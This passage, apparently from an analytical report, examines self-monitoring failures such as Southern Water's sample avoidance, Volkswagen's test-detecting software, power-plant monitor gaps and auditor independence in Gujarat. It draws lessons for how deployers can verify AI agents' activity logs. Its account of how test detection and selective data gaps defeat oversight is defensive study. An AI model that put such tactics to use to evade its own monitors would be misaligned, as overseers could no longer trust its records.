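Some commenters asked NHTSA to add independent verification of the reports. The agency refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), arguing that verification would delay reports meant to give early warning while the evidence is fresh. It also placed "cryptographic audit ledgers" outside the scope of an incident-reporting scheme. NHTSA does check police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported, and it can open an investigation. The refusal is reasonable for an early-warning system, but it leaves the public data a poor basis for judging how safe a company's cars are. NHTSA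 plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give critics another chance to argue for changes.

### Insurance claims as an independent record

Insurance claims provide a crash record that someone other than the maker starts. A driver whose car is damaged by a driverless taxi wants compensation and has no reason to protect the taxi company. In a 2024 study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues used such claims to test the safety of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

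They counted liability claims, which people bring against the party they hold responsible, over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. They estimated how many claims human drivers would have generated over the same distance in the same areas, using data from more than 500,000 claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the expected 78, and two injury claims, 92% fewer than the expected 26.

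The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only two claims. If claims arrive independently, a true average of about seven over that distance could plausibly produce two. The reduction in injury claims would then be a little over 70%, which is still large.

The study is less independent than the insurance claims it uses. Its authors work for Waymo or for Swiss Re, a reinsurer that had worked with Waymo on an earlier comparison. The mileage comes from Waymo, and if it were too high, the claim rate would look too low. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the analysis, because the claims data are private. Still, Waymo would find it much harder to suppress someone else's insurance claim than to leave a crash out of its own report.

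Claims do not show what the software detected or decided, and they miss crashes for which nobody seeks compensation. The study also compared overall rates and did not match individual claims with Waymo's reports to NHTSA. A regulator with access to both could look for the crash report corresponding to each claim. If a reportable crash had a claim but no report, the regulator would have a specific omission for the company to explain.

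## Water companies that measure their own discharges

Many factories and sewage works have to send regulators regular measurements of their own pollution. Under this system of *self-monitoring*, a company that breaks its limits is supposed to supply the evidence against itself. The United States has relied on self-monitoring for water pollution since the 1970s. England handed the sampling of treated sewage to water companies in 2009 and now plans to end the practice.

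### Permits and monthly reports in the United States

The Clean Water Act of 1972 prohibits a plant from discharging pollutants through a pipe into US waters without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or, more often, a state issues the permit. It sets limits for each pipe and specifies where and how often the plant must sample, and whether each sample is taken all at once or combined from small amounts collected over 24 hours.

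The plant enters its results in a *discharge monitoring report*, usually every month. If it samples more often than the permit requires, using an approved method, it must report the extra results too. Otherwise it could keep testing until it got a good result and report only that one.

A senior officer of the company, or a manager the officer has authorised, must sign each report. The signer certifies under penalty of law that the information is "to the best of my knowledge and belief, true, accurate, and complete". Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a report or tampers with the monitoring equipment risks up to two years in prison.

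Unlike a digital signature on a log, this certification expressly covers completeness. It also makes a named person liable for a knowingly false report. But the signer relies on what other people say about the sampling. If a technician always takes samples when the discharge is cleanest and tells nobody, the signer can certify the result in good faith. Because the offence requires knowledge, it is also harder to convict a manager who avoided asking questions.

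A signed discharge report is strong evidence when it shows a violation. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), a federal appeals court refused to let an oil company escape liability by arguing that its own reports contained sampling errors. In both discharge reports and agent logs, an entry that counts against whoever wrote it is easier to rely on than a record that shows no problems.

Several checks supplement the signature:

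| Check | How often | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The EPA's general target is every two years for major plants and every five for smaller ones | Anything that leaves no trace by the time of the visit |
| Split sample, in which the inspector and the plant each analyse half | Only when an inspection includes sampling | False results on other days |
| Test sample of known strength, sent to the plant's laboratory | Yearly for major plants and some smaller ones | A laboratory that is careful only with test samples |
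| Publication of the reported data | Continuous | False numbers that look plausible |
| Lawsuit by citizens over continuing violations | Irregular | Violations that the plant has concealed |

These checks are infrequent compared with the sampling. A plant that samples twice a week produces about 200 results between inspections two years apart. The laboratory tests are useful for finding incompetence but much less useful for finding dishonesty, because the laboratory knows which samples are tests.

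How often plants misreport is hard to measure, because a successfully falsified result looks like a good one. Some studies have found indirect evidence. For example, Benoît Laplante and Paul Rilstone found in 1996 that inspections of pulp and paper mills in Quebec led the mills to report more often, as well as to pollute less.

Lori Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Sheila Olmstead studied more than 500 drinking-water suppliers in Massachusetts in 2009 and found that suppliers could legally avoid a violation by taking extra samples. Under the rule then in force, a supplier with two contaminated samples out of 20 in a month was in violation. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, the contaminated share fell from 10% to 5%, which the rule allowed. The suppliers with the most to gain from extra samples were the most likely to take them. Drinking water comes under a different law from discharges,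 but the study shows that a company can report every result truthfully and still affect whether it is found in violation by choosing how many samples to take.

### How Southern Water avoided its samples

Southern Water runs 365 sewage treatment works in southern England. The Environment Agency, which issues their permits, used to take its own samples of the treated sewage. When *operator self-monitoring* began in 2009, the company took over the sampling. Its samplers were supposed to arrive unannounced and to work separately from the staff running the plant.

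Sometimes a sampler arrives when no treated water is leaving the works, for example at a small site outside the morning and evening peaks. In its guidance, the Agency told companies to count such a "no flow" visit as a pass and did not require another sample. A parallel sampling programme under European law required a new sampling date in the same situation.

Ofwat (2019), the industry's economic regulator, found that Southern Water's staff had exploited this rule between 2010 and 2017. Employees circulated lists of when the next samples were due. If they feared a works would fail, they left no treated water to sample by sending sewage to another works in tankers or recirculating the water inside the plant. Some employees felt pressure from senior managers to do this.

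The resulting "no flow" records were literally true, because staff had manipulated the plant so that no water was flowing when the sampler came. Each visit had an entry, and nobody needed to alter it afterwards. The records could therefore have had integrity, completeness and accuracy in the narrow sense used for agent logs.

Avoiding a few samples could change whether a treatment works passes. Many permits allow some bad results each year, because a single one may be bad luck. According to Ofwat, a works fails only when there is 95% confidence that it exceeds its limit more than 5% of the time. If a works is sampled 12 times a year and exceeds its limit exactly 5% of the time, it would have at least two bad samples in about 12% of years, but at least three in only 2%. Two bad samples are therefore too few for 95% confidence but three are enough, so a works with three could have passed if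 its staff had avoided one of them.

Southern Water also had a strong financial incentive. From 2015, Ofwat penalised the company if too many people were served by works that failed. A fall from 99.9% to 99.8% in the share of people served by compliant works would cost it £16.8 million.

### How the manipulation came to light

In December 2016 the Environment Agency told Ofwat that it was investigating compliance data from Southern Water. Ofwat opened its own investigation and in June 2017 used its legal powers to demand internal documents, including board papers. In November 2017, while collecting old emails to answer that demand, Southern Water found evidence of the avoided samples. Its lawyers then searched about three million emails and attachments for terms such as "no flow" and "next sample".

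The company told Ofwat about the sampling in March 2018. Reuters' *Former Southern Water CEO charged with fraud for ‘manipulating’ wastewater testing* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it found the failures through an internal investigation and reported them as soon as it identified them. That statement is fair but incomplete. The company was searching those emails because a regulator had demanded them.

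Southern Water then reviewed all 584 "no flow" visits from 2010 to 2017, comparing them with tanker records, sampling data and automatic readings from the works. It judged that 99 were very likely artificial and another 71 probably were. The remaining 414 may well have been genuine, which helps explain why the practice was hard to spot. If 300 works each had one sample a month over those eight years, the 170 suspect visits would be about 0.6% of all visits. In that case, a regulator that picked 100 visits at random would have had about a 55% chance of picking none of the suspect ones.

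The review changed the number of works that should have counted as failing:

| Year | Reported as failing | Failing after the review |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 10 of 277 | 10 |
| 2012–13 | 7 of 277 | 7 |
| 2013–14 | 5 of 298 | 12 |
| 2014–15 | 3 of 295 | 6 |
| 2015–16 | 2 of 293 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 2 of 293 | 3 |
| 2017–18 | 2 of 309 | 4 |

The last column counts both very likely and probable cases. Southern Water had described its 2015–16 result as the best in its history. The corrected figures also come from the company's own review, although outside consultants checked the review's method and the effect on the number of failing works.

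Some of the bad data had causes other than deliberate manipulation. A wider internal check found 991 problems at 245 works, including 182 with monitoring equipment and systems. When the company re-examined past spills at several works with better methods, it found it had reported too few at some and too many at others. An outside consultant judged that its spill figures for 2016 and 2017 might be accurate only to within 25%.

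### The settlement and the £90 million fine

Ofwat calculated that Southern Water had avoided £75 million in performance penalties. In October 2019 the company agreed to pay about £126 million. Customers received £91.2 million for the avoided penalties, including an allowance for the delay, and £31.7 million in further rebates. The remaining £3 million was a fine.

The settlement looks less severe as a deterrent. Let *G* be the penalties a company avoids by cheating, *F* the extra amount it pays if caught, and *p* the chance of getting caught. Using Southern Water's figures in millions of pounds:

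```
expected gain   = G − p × (G + F)
break-even p    = G / (G + F)
                = 91.2 / (91.2 + 34.7)  ≈ 0.72
```

Counting only the gain and the penalty, cheating would have been profitable unless the company expected at least a 72% chance of getting caught. This calculation leaves out prosecution, legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, all of which mattered. But it shows why a penalty that mostly takes back the gain is a weak deterrent when detection is unlikely.

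Southern Water's £90 million fine in July 2021 was for sewage spills, not for the avoided samples. Johnson (2021), in *Environment Agency v Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks*, sentenced the company for 51 offences at 17 sites between 2010 and 2015. The offences involved 6,971 discharges of untreated sewage, averaging almost nine hours each.

This case also involved false reporting. The Eastchurch works in Kent consistently reported no spills, but the court counted 257 discharges into the environment. Its permit required it to treat 219 litres a second before diverting any sewage to storm tanks. The flow meter measured only up to 200 litres a second, so it could never have shown that the works met this requirement. Someone had also fixed a board across the inlet, which kept the flow well below the required level.

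Tests on shellfish led the Environment Agency to discover one of the spills, which Southern Water had not reported. In November 2014, samples from the Whitstable area had high levels of *E. coli*, a sign of contamination with faeces. Agency officers visited a Southern Water site and read its diary, which showed that the pumping station had not been sending sewage for treatment the day before the samples were taken.

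The shellfish test gave the Agency a reason to investigate, and the diary showed where the sewage had probably come from. Staff kept the diary to run the site, so they had less reason to make it look good than they would have had with a report to the regulator. But such records were hard to get, because employees at several sites refused to hand over documents or answer questions. Courts convicted three of them of obstruction. The judge found no sign that the company had prompted the investigation by reporting itself.

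The criminal case over the avoided samples came much later. In July 2026, the Environment Agency announced in *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water* that former chief executive Matthew Wright and three other former employees had been charged with conspiracy to defraud. Southern Water itself is charged with breaching its permits. Wright denies all wrongdoing, according to a statement from his solicitor reported by The Water Report.

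Wright had argued that the Agency could prosecute only environmental offences. In *Matthew Wright v Medway Magistrates' Court*, Popplewell (2026) rejected this, reasoning that prosecuting fraud against the monitoring system helps to prevent the pollution that the fraud conceals. English law already made it an offence to intentionally enter false data in a record that a permit requires. But fraud may be a better charge for this conduct, since the "no flow" entries were literally true.

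### Why regulators use self-monitoring

A regulator would need a lot of staff to replace the companies' samplers. About 300 of Southern Water's works have numerical limits, so even one visit a month to each would mean 3,600 visits a year for a single company. In *Response to the end of water companies self-monitoring sewage* (Woodard, 2024), the Rivers Trust, a conservation charity, welcomed an earlier government's promise to end self-monitoring, but warned that without new money for the Environment Agency, the change could mean moving "from self-policing to non-policing".

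Frequent measurements by the company can also catch discharges that occasional independent checks miss. In the 2021 case, monthly spot checks of the coastal waters had looked mostly normal despite thousands of discharges. The judge said this was partly because the checks were so infrequent. A nine-hour spill can easily disperse before the next monthly sample, but the works' own instruments can record it as it happens.

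The operator also knows the plant best and needs most of the data to run it. It can tell a broken sensor from a real spill, and it can warn swimmers before a regulator hears about it. Southern Water did report some later spills promptly. In an October 2021 incident, for example, it told the local council almost immediately (Johnson, 2026, *Environment Agency v Southern Water Sentencing Remarks*).

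The same judgment describes a spill at Margate in July 2019 that the company did not effectively report for 32 hours. By then, two tides had come and gone, and it was difficult to establish how much harm the sewage had done. An alarm that should have alerted the control centre had also failed.

These are good reasons for companies to collect data, but the regulator can accept them without relying on that data alone. They are weakest for the few samples that decide whether a company pays a large penalty, which are the ones Southern Water's staff avoided.

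### England's plan to end self-monitoring

In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which the government had asked to review the industry, recommended moving away from the existing form of operator self-monitoring. According to Envirotech Online's *UK*, it proposed more automation, public data, third-party assurance and intelligence-led inspections. One option was to monitor treated sewage automatically instead of collecting samples by hand.

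The government responded by promising to replace self-monitoring with "open monitoring". Mondaq's *Independent Water Commission final report* describes this as real-time monitoring across the sewage system, with the results published online. Outsiders could then compare the readings with what they see in a river, but the water companies might still control the instruments, and companies have tampered with continuous monitors as well.

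Even the companies' trade body wants the current system of self-monitoring to end. Water UK's *Monitoring and operator self monitoring* cites the system's efficiencies and safeguards but concludes that the public has no faith in it. Honest companies have good reason to agree, because they get little credit for clean results that people do not believe.

The move away from self-monitoring has been slow. A government White Paper in January 2026 confirmed that a single new regulator would take over the water work of Ofwat, the Environment Agency and others, but Clifford Chance's *Reforming the UK water industry* (2026) found few confirmed dates in it. When an MP asked in March whether the government had set a target date for ending self-monitoring, the minister replied that it was still working with regulators on how to move to an "independently verified" model (Hardy, 2026, *Water*). A week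 later, the minister added that the government had yet to complete a detailed assessment of the cost (Hardy, 2026, *Water Companies*).

In July 2026 the Environment Agency still described self-monitoring as the current approach, but it had tightened the rules over the previous year. Companies must now reschedule a sample if no water is flowing, and auditors check that they do. Agency staff shadow the companies' samplers, and the Agency has begun taking some samples of its own to compare with the companies' results.

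The rescheduling rule takes little effort to apply and would have removed much of the benefit of sending sewage away in tankers, although a company might still gain time to fix a problem before the next visit. Shadowing shows whether samplers follow the procedure while someone is watching. The Agency's own samples are the most valuable addition because they provide a second record, but the Agency must choose the dates and keep them secret. Southern Water was also supposed to keep its sampling dates secret, but its staff circulated lists of them.

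Like the Environment Agency, a deployer that relies on a provider's log depends on a record written by the party it is checking. But the Agency can also inspect the works, take its own samples and prosecute, and few deployers of hosted agents have comparable powers.

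## Smokestack monitors and Volkswagen's diesel cars

Southern Water's staff could avoid a sample because a person took it by hand, on a date they had found out. Coal-fired power plants in the United States have instruments in their chimneys that take readings for every hour the plant runs. The power company still owns and maintains the instruments and sends the results to the regulator, so this is self-monitoring too. But a machine writes the record, as with an agent's activity log, and the EPA has had more than 30 years to work out how to check it.

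### How a power plant reports its own emissions

The Acid Rain Program, which dates from 1990, limits the total sulphur dioxide that US power plants emit. The EPA divides the limit into tradable *allowances*, each of which permits one ton of emissions. At the end of the year, a plant must hold at least one allowance for every ton it emitted. If it has too few, it automatically pays a penalty and gives up some of its future allowances. A plant therefore needs one fewer allowance for every ton it leaves out of its reports.

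The EPA published the monitoring rules, Part 75 of its air regulations, in 1993. According to its *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), the agency last revised them in January 2008, and other trading programmes have since adopted them.

According to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), most coal plants must install a *continuous emission monitoring system*, which measures the concentration of each pollutant in the chimney and the flow of gas. A computer uses both measurements to calculate hourly emissions. Some oil and gas plants may instead estimate their emissions from the fuel they burn.

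The monitors have to pass a series of tests before the plant can use them, and then regular checks for as long as they are in service:

| Check | How often | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Daily | The plant compares the monitor's reading with a known value; the error may be at most 5% of the monitor's range, with some exceptions for low ranges |
| Linearity | Usually quarterly | The plant repeats the comparison at several concentrations |
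| Flow against output | Quarterly | The computer checks whether the gas flow still fits the amount of electricity or steam the plant produces |
| Relative accuracy | Every six months, or yearly if the last result was within 7.5% | Testers measure the same gas with a separate reference method approved by the EPA |

If a monitor fails one of these tests, its readings stop counting until the plant fixes the problem. They also stop counting if the plant misses a test deadline and the short grace period after it. A plant that expects a bad result therefore gains little by skipping the test.

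The comparison with the reference method is the strongest of these checks because it doesn't depend on the plant's own monitor. But the plant arranges the test and has to give the state and the EPA's regional office at least 21 days' notice, so it has time to get the monitor working well. The check of gas flow against output is harder to prepare for because it uses data from the whole quarter, but it is fairly loose. A large plant passes if the average deviation is no more than 10% or 15%, depending on how it calculates the flow, so the check could catch a plant that understated its gas flow by 30% but not one that understated it by 5%.

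Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the plant sends the EPA its hourly emissions and operating data, and a named representative certifies that the data are complete and accurate. The EPA's software screens the submission, and a serious error keeps the data out of the official database until an EPA analyst and the plant have resolved it. The agency also searches the data for problems such as long downtime or frequent failed calibrations, and uses the results to choose which plants should be visited. State and local agencies carry out most of the visits.

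This screening is good at finding numbers that are inconsistent or break a reporting rule, but much worse at finding false numbers that look plausible.

### Filling gaps with pessimistic values

Part 75 requires an emissions figure for every hour in which a plant operates, including start-ups, shutdowns and breakdowns. The EPA therefore knows how many entries to expect. If the main monitor has no valid reading for an hour, the plant can use an approved backup monitor or the reference method. If it has neither, its computer fills in a substitute value.

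The formula for that value depends on the monitor's *availability*, the share of the plant's operating hours over a set period for which the monitor has produced valid readings. The table simplifies the rule for sulphur dioxide in *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
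|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before the gap and the hour after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| At least 90% but below 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| At least 80% but below 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
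| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

Only one reading in ten exceeds the 90th percentile, so it is a high but not extreme value. The 720 hours are 30 days of continuous running. The tiers are the same for nitrogen oxides, but the computer looks back over 2,160 hours and uses readings from when the plant was producing a similar amount of power.

If a reliable monitor has a short gap in its data, the plant gets a realistic estimate for the missing values, because even a well-run instrument needs repairs. As the monitor's availability falls, the substitute values become less favourable to the plant. The EPA does not have to prove why the data are missing. England's old "no flow" rule for treated sewage, by contrast, favoured the company.

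### A two-day gap in tons and dollars

A hypothetical coal plant has no equipment for removing sulphur dioxide and runs at constant output, so its emissions rise and fall with the concentration in the chimney. It normally emits 2 tons an hour. Over the last 720 valid hours, its 90th percentile was 2.5 tons, its 95th percentile 2.75 tons and its highest reading 3.5 tons. It could emit at most 5 tons an hour. The example assumes that an allowance costs $200.

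The monitor now breaks down for 48 hours while the plant runs normally and emits 96 tons. The plant has to report more than that in every tier:

| Availability | Value for each hour | Reported for the gap | Cost of the extra tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 2.5 tons | 120 tons | $4,800 |
| At least 90% but below 95% | 2.75 tons | 132 tons | $7,200 |
| At least 80% but below 90% | 3.5 tons | 168 tons | $14,400 |
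| Below 80% | 5 tons | 240 tons | $28,800 |

A plant that loses data by accident pays for tons it did not emit, and each gap costs more if the monitor has been poorly maintained. The plant therefore has a financial reason to repair the monitor quickly.

Deliberate gaps are a harder test of the rule. Suppose the plant burns dirtier coal for those 48 hours, emits 3.5 tons an hour, or 168 tons in total, and switches the monitor off to hide it. With availability of 95% or more, the plant would report only 120 tons and save $9,600. With availability between 80% and 90%, it would save nothing, and below 80% it would pay for 72 tons more than it emitted.

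So a plant with a good monitor can gain by choosing when to lose data, but the rule limits how much. It would do best with gaps of up to 24 hours, because the substitute value is then just the average of the hours before and after the gap. Each lost hour also reduces availability. If the plant runs all year and its monitor never otherwise fails, it can lose about 438 hours before availability drops below 95%. If it hid 1.5 tons in each of those hours, it would avoid reporting 657 tons, less than 4% of its annual emissions, and save about $131,000. Genuine breakdowns would use up some of those hours, and a pattern of gaps could attract an audit.

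Part 75 also guards against plants switching off their pollution controls and monitors together. A plant with equipment for removing sulphur dioxide can use the ordinary substitute values only if it has records showing that the equipment was working properly during the gap in monitoring. Without those records, it must report the highest concentration it could emit. The plant keeps these records itself, so the protection still depends partly on self-reporting.

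Substitution applies only when a reading is missing or invalid, so it does not correct false readings that pass the checks. Stricter limits increase the incentive to produce such readings.

### Chinese monitors and satellite readings

China began requiring certain large polluters to install continuous monitors in 2007. By the end of 2013, more than 14,000 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites. Stricter sulphur dioxide limits took effect for existing coal plants on 1 July 2014. In most regions the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas, but in heavily polluted and populous "key regions" it fell to 50.

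Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked whether the monitors' readings were believable by comparing them with a NASA satellite's measurements of sulphur dioxide over the area around each plant. They collected hourly data from 256 plants in four provinces, but limited the comparison to 35 relatively isolated plants, each with at least half of the power-plant capacity within 35 kilometres. The comparison covered November 2013 to July 2016 and accounted for season and weather.

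Karplus and colleagues give the changes in log points, a unit that overstates large falls. In ordinary percentages, they are:

| Isolated plants | Change in the plants' monitors | Change in the satellite data |
|---|---|---|
| All | −31% | −17% |
| Regions with the 200 limit | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions, with the 50 limit | −40% | About 0% |

The satellite should show a smaller fall in sulphur dioxide than the monitors, because it also picks up the gas from other sources nearby. In the regions with the milder limit, the two records agreed reasonably well. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the records agreed almost exactly. In the key regions, the monitors showed the largest fall, but the satellite detected none.

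Karplus and colleagues consider it plausible that some plants falsified readings or selectively omitted them. They found a further sign of this in gaps in the data, averaging 19 days, when plants reported that their pollution controls were not working properly. Plants in the key regions reported much better compliance after these gaps than before them, while reported compliance elsewhere changed little. The penalty for falsifying data had also historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, which gave plants a financial incentive to falsify readings rather than admit a violation.

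The result for the key regions comes from only 190 monthly observations, probably from seven or eight plants. The monitors recorded a 40% fall, but the margin of error runs from about 4% to 62%, and the satellite data are compatible with a real fall of up to about 17%. A mismatch this size is a good reason to investigate, but it is too uncertain to show how much the plants misreported.

There are also explanations that involve little or no wrongdoing. A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in a column of air, so new pollution from nearby factories could hide a real improvement at a power plant. The researchers checked the monitors of other firms within 35 kilometres and found no significant increase, though those readings are also self-reported. Plants may also have shifted production to dirtier units that had no monitor. In that case, every reading could be accurate while the plant's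 total emissions stayed the same.

Many plants did report results that counted against them. Once the stricter limit took effect, the share of hours in which plants in the key regions reported meeting it fell from about 100% to about 50%. If every manager had been making up numbers, reported compliance would presumably have stayed higher. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have increased as compliance became harder or more expensive.

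### Dirtier air on unmonitored days

Outdoor air monitors in the United States have a different weakness. State and local agencies use them to measure fine particles, and the EPA uses the results to decide whether a county meets national air quality standards. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money.

Many of these monitors operate only one day in six to save money. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the full schedule of monitoring dates for the next year, so anyone who wants cleaner readings knows when to cut pollution.

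Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare particle levels in the air on monitored and unmonitored days. The study covers 1,193 sites that were monitored once every six days between 2001 and 2013, and uses particle levels in the 10-by-10-kilometre square around each site. There is no reason for weather or traffic to follow a six-day cycle, so particle levels should be the same on both groups of days.

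On average, the air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, a small difference that is roughly the same as between weekdays and weekends. The gap rose to more than 7% when another bad reading would do the most harm, after a month in which the county's particle level had exceeded the annual standard. There was no detectable difference when the previous month's level had been far below the standard.

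Zou tested the explanation in several ways. The gap did not appear at sites with daily monitoring, or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites where the monitor eventually closed, the gap was about 2.1% before the closure and disappeared afterwards. Together these results make coincidence very unlikely. Sites that monitored one day in three had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, so doubling the frequency might remove most of the problem.

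It is less clear who was responsible. Local governments sometimes issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy on days with bad air, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. However, Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, which is probably too few to explain much of the gap. Counties with many wood-product manufacturers tended to have large gaps. These factories pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they may find it easier than others to cut back for a day.

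The satellite cannot settle this question. It passes over at about 10:30 in the morning, so it provides only one snapshot a day, and it measures how much particles in the whole column of air dim sunlight, which is an indirect guide to the air at ground level. The resulting errors largely average out over thousands of days, but for one factory on one day they could easily be larger than the effect. The Chinese study has the same limitation, so satellites are much better at detecting a pattern across many sites than at proving that a particular operator cheated.

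Some agencies may also have switched monitors off when they expected bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for this and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Those shutdowns left gaps in the record, whereas the one-in-six schedule could produce a full set of accurate readings that still made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

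### How Volkswagen's cars passed the official test

Volkswagen built the same weakness into its cars. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a carmaker must show in a laboratory test that the car's emissions meet federal limits. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and instruments measure the exhaust.

According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen's engineers and managers decided to cheat on the emissions test after realising that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough American customers. To detect the test, the cars' software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA's list quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. This combination was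 easy to recognise because every official test followed the same procedure.

The software turned the emissions controls fully on when it detected a test and made them less effective in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the resulting emissions at up to 40 times the limit in cars with 2-litre engines and up to nine times in those with 3-litre engines. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

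### Measuring the cars on the road

The discovery came from a small research project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in everyday driving. The award was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, in cities and up a mountain in California. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, also ran two of the cars through the official test in its own laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

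| Car | Official test in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 grams per kilometre | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 grams per kilometre | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Not tested | Around or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The report does not name the carmakers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

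A faulty portable instrument cannot explain a gap this large. When the engineers ran it alongside the laboratory's equipment on Vehicle B, it read 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory's equipment read 0.018. The engines were also warm during the road tests, which should have made emissions lower than in the official test, which includes a cold start. Apart from the mountain route, Vehicle C more or less met the limit in ordinary driving, so it was possible for a diesel car to meet the limit on the road.

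Still, the measurements did not show why the Volkswagens polluted so much. Thompson and colleagues suggested technical reasons for Vehicle B's results, including a catalyst that was too small and a system that conserved exhaust-cleaning fluid. They also warned against generalizing from three cars. Regulators did not get an admission from Volkswagen until more than a year after the report. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reports that the company at first denied using software to cheat emissions tests, then admitted it in September 2015. Even after that, employees were deleting computer files and other evidence.

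In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. One of the felonies was obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the Department of Justice. The company had already settled with environmental authorities and car owners for about $15 billion. Together, these sums come to about $33,000 for each affected car in the United States. Penalties on this scale should deter other carmakers more than Southern Water's settlement would deter water companies, but Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years before anyone measured them properly on the road.

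### Accurate readings of unusual behaviour

The laboratory results correctly showed what the cars emitted on the rollers, such as 0.016 grams per kilometre for one Volkswagen. As with Southern Water's "no flow" visits, the record was accurate but the behaviour it recorded was deceptive. Volkswagen let regulators and buyers believe that its cars behaved the same way on the road.

The two cases call for different remedies. If Chinese plants falsified their readings, a second instrument in the same chimney at the same time could expose them. A second laboratory instrument would not have caught Volkswagen, because it would have agreed with the first. The engineers found the problem because they measured under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. The EPA seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it announced within a week of accusing Volkswagen that it would add screening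 for such software to its checks on new cars.

Continuous monitoring avoids much of this problem because it covers normal operation as well as tests. A power plant can't pass by running cleanly for an hour if every hour counts towards its annual total. Its operators still know the date of the reference test and could treat the monitor differently that day. The daily and quarterly checks only partly make up for that.

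Part 75 can penalise gaps because it requires a reading for every operating hour. A deployer that wants to penalise missing log entries in the same way first needs its own count of the agent's tasks or deliveries. The deployer also needs to check the agent during ordinary work, at times the provider cannot predict, because even an accurate log of a test may not show how the agent normally behaves.

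## The Gujarat experiment: who chooses and pays the auditor

A deployer without the staff to make such checks could rely on an outside auditor. Often the provider has already hired one and can send its customers the report. Similarly, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors and send the auditors' reports to their regulator since 1996. Starting in 2009, economists tested how truthful those reports were, and whether auditors reported differently when the factory no longer chose or paid them.

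### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Its inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits, so the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit as well. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and report to both the plant and the board.

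The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees and had to get a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three consecutive years. If the board found a report inaccurate, it could withdraw the firm's certificate and void its reports on other plants. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

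*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how little these rules achieved. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) for an audit, but auditing a textile plant, the most common type in the study, should have cost about 40,000. At that price many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The board did not trust the reports either, so it barely reviewed them.

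A plant could shop around for an auditor who would give it a favorable report, and an auditor known for leniency would win more clients. An auditor who had agreed on the result in advance could also save money by not measuring anything.

### Four changes at 233 plants

The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

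- *Assignment.* The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- *Payment.* The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, whatever the readings showed. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- *Re-measurement.* Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit. They measured the same pollutants, in the same places and with the same methods.
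- *A bonus for accuracy, in 2010 only.* The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

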